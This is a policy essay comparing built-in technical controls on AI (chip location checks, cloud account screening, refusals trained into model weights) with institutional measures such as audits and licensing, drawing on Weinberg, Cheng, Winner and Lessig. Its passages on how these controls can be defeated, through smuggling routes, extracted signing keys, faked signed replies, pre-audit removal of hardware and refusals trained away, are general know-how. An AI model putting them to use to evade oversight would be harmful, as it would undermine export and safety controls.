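# Should AI oversight be built into hardware and software, or pursued through institutional reform?

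## What it means to build oversight into chips, cloud services and models

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking who builds and uses powerful AI systems, what they do with them, and whether they follow the rules. People do most of this work: officials grant licences, auditors visit sites, and company staff look into customers. Engineers can also build some of the checks into the technology, so that a chip, an online service or an AI model carries them out automatically. Governments and companies use or propose both approaches, often for the same problem, as with the trade in AI chips.

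### A restricted chip and two ways to find it

Export controls are government limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, but many still get there. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times report, traces nearly 400 servers with such chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. (Nvidia, which designs the chips, says it followed the rules.) Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tells Tavenner, investigators know only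 about the smuggling they detect, and it matters a lot whether the hidden part is 50% or 90%. Smuggling is easy to hide because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes several likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

One answer is to send an inspector, as BIS does in its end-use checks. An officer finds out whether the goods are where the paperwork puts them and whether the buyer uses them as promised. BIS (2025) calls these checks a critical element of its work. There were over 1,400 of them in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, for controlled goods of every kind, according to the findings of a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in mid-2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head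 defends budget hike request* (2025). With 12, each officer had more than a hundred checks a year to make. For fiscal 2027 the bureau has asked Congress for 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

On-site inspections can meet resistance or fail to locate the chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told US senators in December 2026 that the company had tried to inspect the systems of Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia, had met resistance, and had stopped supplying it in June 2025, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to take a census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Bloomberg found that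 Megaspeed's imports continued after the cutoff, as Stanciuc reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after the FBI asked them to trace Nvidia chips, and found empty server racks, according to Soeriaatmadja's *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The raid did not establish where the chips were.

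Chips can also be built so that their location can be checked remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after a 10-millisecond round trip has come from at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem closer is much harder, because someone would have to steal its key or compromise the landmark. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle, and with several landmarks, the chip must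 be where the circles overlap.

The signed reply is a simple case of attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a statement about its identity, software or state. The private key stays inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way. If an attacker extracts the private key, the signature proves nothing, which is why tamper resistance is a major part of such proposals.

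CSET compared five ways of locating a chip: visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only visits and geolocation by timed replies met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This result comes from a model of smuggling, and CSET still recommends visits for following up. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that timed replies show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip without power cannot reply, and the lack of a reply reveals little about where it is.

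### Three places to put a control

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, as training and running a modern AI model requires. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia and a few other companies design these chips, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, and data-centre operators install them by the thousand. After the sale, the owner physically holds the chip, but the designer usually still writes the firmware and drivers, the low-level software the chip needs to run. The owner and the designer therefore each have some control over the chip, and a rule could apply to either.

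Chips are an attractive place for rules because they are scarce, hard to copy and made by a handful of firms, while data and algorithms spread around the world at almost no cost. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would leave nearly everyone else unaffected. Some controls would not require new chips, because they could arrive as firmware or driver updates that use security features already in the hardware.

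A cloud service rents out computing power on machines in the provider's data centre, which customers use over the internet. Unlike a chip designer, the provider has a named account and payment record for each customer, can measure how much the customer uses, and can cut off access. AI companies sell access to their models in much the same way, through an application programming interface (API) that lets customers use a model while it stays on the provider's computers. Every request and answer passes through those computers, where software can log, filter or refuse it.

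A model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can change or withdraw the model at any time. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Any control over such a model has to be applied before release or built into the weights, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests.

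### Where the line runs, and where it blurs

A built-in mechanism, such as the location check, is a control that a chip, online service or model is designed to carry out itself. An institutional rule is a control that people and organisations carry out, such as the end-use check, a licence, an audit, an inspection or a reporting duty.

A location check depends on people as well as technology. Somebody has to decide to require it, and somebody has to run the landmarks, look after the keys, and compare each answer with a list of where the chips ought to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends a central chip registry alongside the check. Somebody also has to act when an answer doesn't match the list. Avellar is explicit that verification mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance by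 themselves. Somebody must also decide who gets the data. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports a US bill on location checks, says that under the bill companies would hold the data and alert the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Even a much more ambitious device would need people to write its rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with an extra processor, to serve as a "trusted third party" between states that would not trust any human inspector. The extra processor could enforce a set of rules, and could block the chip if its owner did not install a firmware update every three months, for example. The paper leaves open who would write the rules, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

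Inspectors need records and instruments. Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce new chip rules because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country, the minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in December 2026, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips exported to China under licence to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Recipients will probably rely heavily on software to meet this legal duty. Legislators also mix technical and institutional measures. A House committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts "periodic on-site audits" as a kind of "chip security mechanism".

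A workable test is whether the check runs without anyone deciding to run it when nothing has gone wrong. If it does, it is a built-in mechanism, regardless of who ordered it or who reads the result. If a person has to visit, read, approve or sign, it is an institutional rule, whatever tools that person uses. By this test, the January 2026 licence condition is an institutional rule that a company may meet with a built-in mechanism, and such combinations are common.

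### Three matched pairs

Each place of control has a useful matched pair, meaning a built-in mechanism and an institutional rule aimed at the same problem. Comparing a mechanism and a rule that address different problems, such as a location check and a whistleblower law, would teach very little.

For chips, the built-in measure is a location check, and its institutional counterpart is an on-site audit. Both aim to find hardware that is not where it should be. The location check can cover every chip that has power and a connection, every day, but it shows only where the chip is. Auditors can also ask who is using the machines, though they reach few sites.

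The two approaches for cloud services are automated account screening and a licensing duty on operators. Screening software compares customers with lists of barred parties, looks for suspicious patterns of use, and blocks accounts. Under a licensing duty, an operator needs a government's permission before it serves certain customers. The United States moved in this direction in November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips in data centres that give companies headquartered in China large-scale remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the requirement. Screening is faster than licensing but relies on what the customer discloses, whereas a licensing officer can demand to know who owns the customer.

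For models, the two approaches are training safeguards into the weights and regulating the release of those weights. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon, and the safeguard stays in every copy of the weights, at least until somebody trains it away. A release rule applies only once, when a developer wants to publish the weights. There are few real examples of release rules. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from January 2025, put an export control on model weights, but only for certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights closed, so it did not govern open release.

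### Four stages of spread

People who say that a control has "spread" may mean that legislatures have voted for it, that it is in the machines, that it is running, or that it works. These are four stages, and a control can stop at any of them. For the location check and the on-site audit they look like this:

| Stage | Location check | On-site audit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted on paper | A law or company policy calls for it | A law or licence condition calls for it |
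| Installed | Chips carry the keys and software, and landmarks are running | An agency has auditors, a budget and a right of entry |
| In use | Chips answer challenges, and staff read the results | Auditors make visits and record what they find |
| Effective | Fewer chips reach forbidden users than would have without it | Fewer chips reach forbidden users than would have without it |

BIS never enforced the diffusion framework's control on model weights. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, including the weights control, according to Morrison Foerster.

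A control can also be installed, used and accurate, yet fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose an imaginary country, Ardenia, wants to keep another, Belmark, from training advanced AI models. It bans chip exports to Belmark and requires a location check on every AI chip it exports elsewhere. Two years later, all 100,000 exported chips pass the location check daily, staff read the logs, and every chip is where its licence requires, in a data centre in a neutral third country. But a Belmark company rents 60,000 of them over the internet, as it did before the law. The check doesn't prevent remote use, so Belmark has as much computing power as before.

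*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that a GPU in a Singapore server might be working for a US company or might belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against treating location as the whole problem, but a weak one against using location checks to catch chips physically smuggled into China. Audits can also fail unnoticed. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a site could move incriminating hardware out before the auditors arrive and still get a clean report.

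*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, asks whether embedded technical controls can "substitute for institutional enforcement". The physicist Alvin Weinberg's idea of a technological fix, an invention that reduces a social problem without first changing people's motives, gives some reason to expect technical controls to spread faster. But the total effect of a control depends on its reach multiplied by its results, so the kind that spreads faster may not achieve more. If smuggling were equally common everywhere, a location check that covered every exported chip and prevented one diversion in twenty would do as much good as audits that covered a tenth of the chips and prevented half the diversions among them. In practice, smuggling is more common in some places than others, and competent auditors go first to the sites that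 look suspicious, so the audits would probably prevent more.

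## Why a device might spread faster than a reform

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped design reactors for the wartime atomic bomb project and then ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix". In his lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how far engineers could take over problems usually left to lawmakers, teachers and preachers. He gave the basic reasons for expecting a built-in mechanism to spread faster than an institutional rule.

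### Few decisions and a clear test

Weinberg argues that a social problem exists because many people behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. Solving it requires persuading them to give up an immediate gain for a distant common benefit, and keeping them persuaded. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. President Kennedy decided almost alone to send a man to the moon, and each scientist on the bomb project had to decide whether to join, but did not have to decide again before every experiment. Technical success is also easier to recognise, since a rocket either reaches orbit or doesn't, while nobody can say exactly when a city's air is clean enough.

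Weinberg therefore proposed looking for "Quick Technological Fixes", which would remove a social problem or turn it into an easier one without making people any less greedy or lazy. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, finds the same idea, before it had that name, in the speeches of Howard Scott, who led a movement for government by engineers. Scott often told how streetcar passengers kept falling from crowded platforms, despite laws, policing and public education, until engineers built streetcars without platforms.

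The argument also applies to AI chips. If export controls rely on honesty, every distributor, reseller and data-centre operator has to be honest at every sale, whereas a chip's designer has to agree only once to build a location check into every later chip.

### How Weinberg's own examples turned out

Weinberg thought the intrauterine device (IUD) was probably the most important new fix. A woman only has to decide once to accept an IUD, whereas taking the contraceptive pill requires motivation every day. India's government was contributing five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million, but Weinberg reported no results. He granted that somebody still had to persuade each woman to accept the device, and mentioned a proposal to pay women who did, which is a social measure. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*,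 notes that the IUD also shifted power towards medical experts, an example of hidden politics, meaning choices about power and values that are built into a design without open debate.

Weinberg's bolder example was the hydrogen bomb. He argued that it made large wars less likely because a leader who ordered an attack would have perhaps a 50% chance of signing his own death warrant. Fear would be enough to deter leaders, without any improvement in their morals. But this example fails his own test of clear success, because people can see that a bomb works without knowing whether it prevented a war. Similarly, a location check can be shown to work as a device long before anyone knows whether it has reduced smuggling.

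Weinberg made a forecast for one of his examples, nuclear desalination. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons of water. Separating that much fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about half a cent at the price he expected from very large reactors. That left about 19 cents for equipment, transport and the energy that a real plant would waste. He had "little doubt" that huge plants producing both water and electricity would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years. He thought the first would probably supply Los Angeles with 150 million gallons a day at about 22 cents per thousand.

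Nobody built the Los Angeles plant. Weinberg and Lewis Strauss, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, also worked with Israeli and Egyptian engineers on a plan for the Middle East, but the Johnson administration did not take it up, according to Johnston. The Soviet Union, and later Japan and India, ran small nuclear desalination plants. Large plants appeared around the Persian Gulf within Weinberg's twenty years, but they burned oil and gas. He was right that engineers could supply desert cities from the sea, though not that reactors would power the plants. The reactors needed approval from only a few officials and utilities, so a few refusals were enough to stop them.

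Weinberg called technological fixes "metastable", meaning that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main example was peace through the hydrogen bomb, which was fragile in the short run because whoever struck first had an advantage, and in the long run because poor nations would not accept their position for ever. His remedies, civil defence and more desalination, were further fixes. He ended by conceding that "Technology will never replace social engineering", though it could give social engineering more time. A location check would be metastable in this sense if it moved Chinese companies from smuggling chips to renting them abroad.

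### An early test and the historians' verdict

In a 1967 passage that Johnston quotes, Weinberg argued more directly that people can devise a new technology and bring it into use more easily than a new social arrangement. In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (1973), the sociologists Etzioni and Remp tested ideas of this kind by reviewing evaluations of four shortcuts: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. To count as a shortcut, an approach had to work without very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning or a revolution. According to the publisher's summary, Etzioni and Remp indicate that technological handling of such problems "may be the answer".

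Their four cases differ a good deal in how many decisions they remove. Antabuse makes people ill if they drink, but it works only while the patient keeps taking it, which brings back the daily choice that Weinberg disliked in the contraceptive pill. Methadone must also be taken regularly, though it relieves a craving. In a book on methadone from the same year, Dorothy Nelkin expected it to have a tenuous future as a fix, according to Points' *Intolerable Normalcies*.

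A breath analyser is only used when a police officer stops a driver, so it is an inspector's tool and part of an institutional rule. British drink-driving deaths fell by 85%, from 1,450 in 1980 to 220 in 2020, while other road deaths fell by roughly 72%, according to Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won*. These figures don't separate the device's effect from the effects of changes in the law, policing and public attitudes to drunk drivers.

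Historians have been more critical of technological fixes. Thomas Hughes concluded from a set of case studies that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". Johnston finds that Weinberg's examples were brief and appealed to common sense more than to thorough analysis, and that his definition varied. Sometimes a fix was a stopgap while society worked on the real problem, and sometimes it was a large system that would make social science unnecessary. The stopgap is much easier to defend. In a later book chapter, *The Future for Fixing*, Johnston (2020) adds that human systems repeatedly had to adapt to support fixes that their promoters had presented as wholly technical. Weinberg himself came to believe that safe nuclear power needed clusters of reactors far from cities, under heavy guard and tended by a permanent "nuclear priesthood" of specialists, which would be a very large institution.

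Hughes probably overstated the failure rate, because he relied on cases that historians had picked out afterwards as technological fixes. A fix that works without trouble, like a streetcar door, soon stops looking like a fix, so historians are less likely to study it. Weinberg replied to his critics that social reforms go wrong more often than technical ones, but he didn't count cases either.

### Three rules for telling good fixes from bad

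Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offered a way to sort the cases in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both matter greatly and both have attracted a lot of research, but vaccines work reliably almost everywhere, while no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the three rules they drew from this:

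- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution. A vaccine does, and so it works even in what they call a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system. A reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
- People must be able to judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. When they can, doctors, parents, schools and insurers start to pull in the same direction.
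- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines had one two centuries ago.

The built-in measures in the three matched pairs meet these rules to different degrees. A location check provides part of the solution to smuggling. It can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place without relying on the owner's honesty, but somebody then has to recover the chip or punish the seller. Automated account screening at a cloud provider provides less of the solution, because the hard part is knowing who the customer really is. A refusal trained into a model's weights provides nearly all of it, as long as the model recognises the request and nobody alters that copy of the model.

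The technical performance of all three is easier to measure than their effect on outcomes. Engineers can measure how accurately a check locates a chip, how many accounts the software blocks, and how often a model refuses a list of test requests. But investigators do not know how much smuggling they miss, so they would struggle to say how much a location check had prevented. A blocked customer may come back under another name. People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse, as when a biologist and a would-be poisoner ask the same question.

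The location check has the best technical core because it relies on digital signatures and network timing, which are both well established. Screening software has a core in matching names against lists of barred parties, but spotting suspicious use is less standardised. Developers of open-weight models share a general method for training refusals, but have no standard way to make them survive further training.

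On these rules the location check should be the most promising of the three, though none of them fits the rules as well as a vaccine does. The rules deserve only moderate trust, because they come from one contrast and Sarewitz and Nelson's own application of them has held up poorly. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that they concluded climate research would do better to focus on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air than on low-emission energy. Solar power has since spread across the world, while air capture is still tiny.

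### What governments tend to choose

Weinberg, Sarewitz and Nelson wrote mainly about what technology can do. Research on instrument choice, or why governments pick one policy tool over another, covers whether anyone will adopt the technology.

The political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Tools of Government* (1983), sorted policy tools by the resource they use. A government can use its central place in an information network (which Hood calls nodality), its legal authority, its money, or its organisation, meaning its own staff and equipment. It can use each of these to find things out or to change what people do. A government that audits a site uses a great deal of organisation to find things out. If it instead requires chips to have a location check, it relies mainly on its authority over the chip's designer, who does much of the work.

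A prediction follows fairly naturally from Hood's scheme, although the scheme itself is only a classification. Money and staff run down with use, so a government with strong legal powers and few inspectors should lean towards the built-in mechanism. The United States fits this description because it has few export control officers abroad and legal power over the leading chip designer. A country that hosts data centres but has no chip designer under its laws is in the opposite position, because it can send inspectors immediately but can only ask a foreign company to redesign a chip.

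The legal scholar Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, is more pessimistic about adoption. He contrasts "fiat", a command backed by punishment, with "structure", an arrangement that makes the unwanted act harder or less profitable. If the post office collected letters in open wicker baskets and neighbours kept stealing the letters, fiat would mean longer sentences and an occasional policeman watching a basket, while structure would mean a steel mailbox. Some structural laws make the offence difficult, as the mailbox does, and others make offenders easier to catch, as cameras do. A trained refusal is of the first kind, while a location check is of the second and still needs a law and someone to enforce it.

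Cheng's best evidence that structure works comes from US estimates of unpaid income tax for 1985, 1988 and 1992.

| Type of income | How the government secures the tax | Share of tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employers withhold it from pay | Under 1% |
| Interest | Banks report payments to the tax agency | 2–3% |
| Dividends | Companies report payments to the tax agency | 7–10% |
| Farming | Mostly left to the taxpayer to declare | 31–32% |
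| Other self-employment | Mostly left to the taxpayer to declare | 32–35% |

The differences are large, but withholding is not the only way farmers and employees differ, and cash income is easier to hide under any system. Withholding is also an institutional rule, because employers have a duty to do it. The figures are therefore good evidence for working through a few central organisations, but only indirect evidence for building controls into machines.

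Cheng gives several reasons why legislatures neglect structural laws even though they work well. Many legislators are lawyers, who think in terms of prohibitions. A new offence seems to cost nothing, since the police and courts already exist, while a structural law needs research, and each part of it may provoke a different interest group. Citizens may object to a control that leaves them no choice, or that they cannot see. A weakly enforced ban can also suit both sides of a political dispute, because one side gets its law and the other carries on much as before.

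Cheng's cases support this. Congress introduced withholding on wages in 1913, repealed it two years later, and brought it back only under the financial pressure of the Second World War. It extended withholding to interest and dividends in 1982, then repealed that extension the next year after the financial industry campaigned against it. Speed governors are an even clearer example. When Cheng wrote, new American cars already had devices that capped their speed, but manufacturers set them to protect the tyres, at 137 miles per hour for one BMW. Lawmakers could have required a lower setting but had not.

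Cheng also observes that the loudest opponents of structural laws are often middlemen, such as banks and restaurants, because tax evaders can hardly lobby for evasion. For AI chips, this suggests watching for opposition from companies that sell chips and rent out computing power more than from smugglers.

Weinberg and Cheng are mostly talking about different stages, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Weinberg's argument is strongest for installation, since a designer who has agreed to a device can put it in every unit. Cheng explains why the designer may never agree. An institutional rule has roughly the reverse problem, because a legislature can pass it easily but thousands of people then have to carry it out.

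### The arithmetic of all or nothing

A simple sum puts the two together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government and the chip industry agree on a location check, and that it would then cover 80% of AI chips. Its expected coverage is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. An audit rule that is already in force does better on this measure if the operators who comply with it hold more than 40% of the chips. If the rule might also fail to pass, its coverage needs the same discount. A rule with a 90% chance of passing and 50% compliance has an expected coverage of 45%, and still comes out ahead. (These numbers are all invented for illustration.)

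The check's 40% coverage is an average of two possible outcomes, 80% and zero. Audits tend to produce a result between those two. With 100 operators of equal size, each with a 45% chance of complying, coverage would nearly always fall between 35% and 55%. This assumes that the operators decide independently. If the agency loses its budget, they may all stop complying together, so the rule also carries a risk of no coverage.

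Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on what partial coverage achieves. If every covered chip does the same amount of good, the option with the higher average coverage is better. If smugglers can switch to uncovered chips, covering 45% may achieve very little, and an even chance of covering 80% is the better bet. If auditors start with the most suspicious sites, the first few visits may do much of the good, and comparing averages undervalues modest but dependable coverage.

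A check delivered by software update could reach most existing chips quickly, while one that needs new hardware spreads only as new chips are sold. When chips sold since the agreement make up half of all chips in use, a check on 80% of the new ones covers 40% of the total, and the expected coverage is only 20%.

Now suppose that one company supplies the whole 80% and has a 50% chance of agreeing. Coverage will be either 80% or zero, with an expected value of 40%. If four companies instead supply 20% each, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, expected coverage is still 40%, but the chance of getting nothing falls from one in two to one in sixteen, as does the chance of getting the full 80%. A single dominant supplier therefore makes both extremes more likely but does not by itself raise expected coverage.

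It could raise the average by making agreement more likely. Cheng thinks central institutions are easier to regulate because they are few, have known addresses and have a lot to lose by disobeying. A dominant supplier also has less reason to fear losing customers to a domestic rival that sells chips without the check. But it has the money and the motive to lobby, as the banks did over withholding, and its customers may turn to foreign chips outside the law's reach, which would lower the 80%.

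If a failed first attempt at agreement is followed by a second with the same independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, and the device's expected coverage rises to 60%. But a dominant supplier also makes a control more likely to fail abruptly when one part is defeated. If all the covered chips share one design, a flaw that lets owners fake the signed replies could take coverage from 80% back to zero, even after everyone had agreed.

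## What a built-in rule decides, and who can contest it

Coverage measures how many chips carry a control, but not what the control lets the chips' owners and users do, or how they could object to it. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known account of how design determines what people can do, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and he made two separate claims about how machines are involved in those arrangements.

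### Machines and power

One claim is that a design can settle a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could run, in order to destroy the iron moulders' union at his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time McCormick had used them to destroy the union.

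Nobody has to intend such a result. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that saved growers five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of no one who had claimed this was a plot.

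Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose a design when they first introduce it, because money, equipment and habit then make the early choices hard to change. He therefore compares design with legislation, and thinks that small features deserve as much attention as the decision to have the technology. A legislature may debate whether AI chips should have a location check, but leave engineers to choose the features that determine who gets cut off.

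Winner's other claim is that some technologies favour certain forms of authority. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any government, while solar panels, according to their advocates, suit local control but don't require it. Winner is more cautious about this claim, and asks whether railways and refineries really need central management or whether people have come to accept that they do.

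A chip that needs a periodic licence to run resembles the bomb in one respect, because somebody has to keep issuing licences for as long as anyone wants to use the chip. The issuer need not be a single company or government. A location check is less demanding, because the chip would still work if every landmark server closed.

### The bridges on Long Island

Winner's most famous example is also his weakest. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks and roads between the 1920s and the 1970s, built some 200 low overpasses over Long Island's parkways. Winner, following Robert Caro's 1974 biography, wrote that Moses wanted to block twelve-foot-tall buses and so keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from his park at Jones Beach.

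In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found that the story rested on two interviews Caro conducted decades after the events. Almost all American parkways barred buses and lorries, so a bus could not lawfully have used the road however high the bridges were. Raising them would have cost a great deal, and people could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads. According to Cannato, in *Buttigieg's 'Systemic Racism' Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, a bus company was running daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach in 1937.

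Thomas Campanella of Cornell University later measured the bridges, and Braverman (2017) quotes the results in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. Clearances averaged 2.73 metres on Moses's parkway, against 2.94 to 3.13 metres on three comparable parkways nearby. That Moses's bridges were unusually low is some evidence for Caro's story. But the extra lowering would have made little difference to a twelve-foot bus, which at 3.66 metres is taller than the average clearance on any of the four roads. The measurements also don't show why Moses's bridges were built lower.

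Winner's general point still holds, because his other examples, the moulding machines and the harvester, don't depend on the bridges. The bridges also still show how a design can outlast a rule. If New York decided to allow buses on its parkways, it could change the rule in a day, but it would then have to rebuild the overpasses.

Joerges concludes instead that the power of a built object comes from authorisation, meaning who has the right to use the object and who can change that right, and rarely from its shape. This seems too strong for bridges, since a low bridge stops a tall bus no matter who owns either of them. But it fits chips very well, because a chip that checks for a signature will do whatever the holder of the signing key allows.

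### How code regulates

Lawyers came to similar conclusions about computer networks in the 1990s. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on a network's users, alongside the rules that governments make. Even a default setting can do this. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand and encourage these technical rules. Kaminski (2023) points out that the people who write them work outside the law's own institutions, and Katyal (2022) describes the after-effects of decades in which governments did little about this.

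Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous with the phrase "code is law", in the book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* and in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig distinguishes four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which for him includes software. Law and norms may punish someone who breaks into a house, but only afterwards, while a lock on the door constrains them immediately. Lessig also argued that if governments can regulate software, they can control what millions of people do by giving orders to the few firms that write it.

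Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, replied that software is more than a kind of architecture. Software is like a wall in that it works automatically, without anyone deciding each case, and immediately, by blocking an act instead of punishing it later, but it can also apply almost any rule that a programmer can state exactly. Grimmelmann imagines a virtual drinks machine that serves only customers who have never hit or shaken another machine. That precision helps answer an objection from readers, reported in Princeton CITP's *Regulation by Software*, that software is nothing special if every designed object regulates, even a toothpick.

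A program applies fixed rules, so it treats like cases alike and nobody can get a favour by pleading. It also uses only the facts that its programmer thought relevant in advance. It can be opaque, because users see what it blocks but not the rule behind the block. Many people who use a streaming player with no "save" button never realise that somebody decided to leave it out. Users also cannot ignore a program's rules. If two businesses settle a matter in a way the law does not provide for, the legal system will not intervene unless one of them complains. Software applies its rule regardless, and the most they can do is undo the result.

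Software controls are also brittle, meaning they tend to fail abruptly when one part is defeated or conditions change. Programmers have opened security holes in operating systems by typing one equals sign where they needed two, and attackers can write programs that try the same attack on millions of machines.

Part of this account is out of date, because language models can take an excuse or an unusual circumstance into account, which no program could do in 2005. A filter that uses one may therefore behave more like an official applying a vague standard, but it is no easier to understand. Grimmelmann observed that even the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not explain its moves, and the developers of a language model are in much the same position. The check inside a chip still cannot take circumstances into account, because it only tests whether a signature is valid.

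### Rules that nobody can break

In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006), the legal scholar Roger Brownsword argues that people can choose to do right only if they are also able to do wrong. A design that makes wrongdoing impossible takes away that choice, which Brownsword is inclined to think is essential to human dignity. SCL's *Regulating Technologies*, a report on one of his lectures, describes the danger as a shift from moral to merely prudential motives.

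Brownsword doubts the hardest part of his own argument, that the chance to be good should matter more than physical safety. His doubt seems right for AI chips, because most of the parties are companies and states, and few people would accept a greater risk of an engineered disease to give a chip broker the chance to choose honesty.

But making a breach impossible also prevents justified disobedience, which matters for companies as much as for individuals. Suppose a hospital's licence for a diagnostic system lapses on a Friday night. Under an institutional rule, the hospital can keep the system running and explain itself to an official on Monday. It can't do that if the chips stop working. People also sometimes break a rule openly to show that it is wrong, and they can't do this if the machine makes a breach impossible. How much is lost depends on the control. A location check only makes a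 breach easier to detect, so an owner can still disobey and take the consequences, whereas a licence to run is meant to prevent the breach.

### Five decisions inside a control

Any built-in control on AI involves at least five decisions, even if its designers never discuss them:

- Who holds the signing keys, or whatever else gives the power to say yes?
- Who sets the thresholds, and who can change them?
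- What happens when a check fails?
- Who sees the data?
- Who hears an appeal?

Suppose a government requires every exported advanced AI chip to hold a current licence. The issuer writes a short message containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, and signs it with a private key. The chip stores the matching public key, verifies the signature, and runs until the date passes. It needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. The flexible hardware guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce such a rule.

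The issuer can stop every chip by not renewing its licence. This gives a chip designer that issues licences power over its own customers. If a government is the issuer, foreign owners depend on its goodwill, and China already objects to Nvidia chips partly for fear of remote shutdown. Whoever signs the chip's firmware can also take over the licensing if a firmware update can replace the public key in the chip. If no update can replace the key, the first choice of issuer is fixed for the life of the chip.

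Somebody has to decide how long a licence lasts, and perhaps how many chips a site may have before it needs one. When BIS changes an export rule, it publishes the new text, and companies, journalists and courts can read it. But a licence issuer could change these limits on its server overnight without telling anyone, unless a law required notice.

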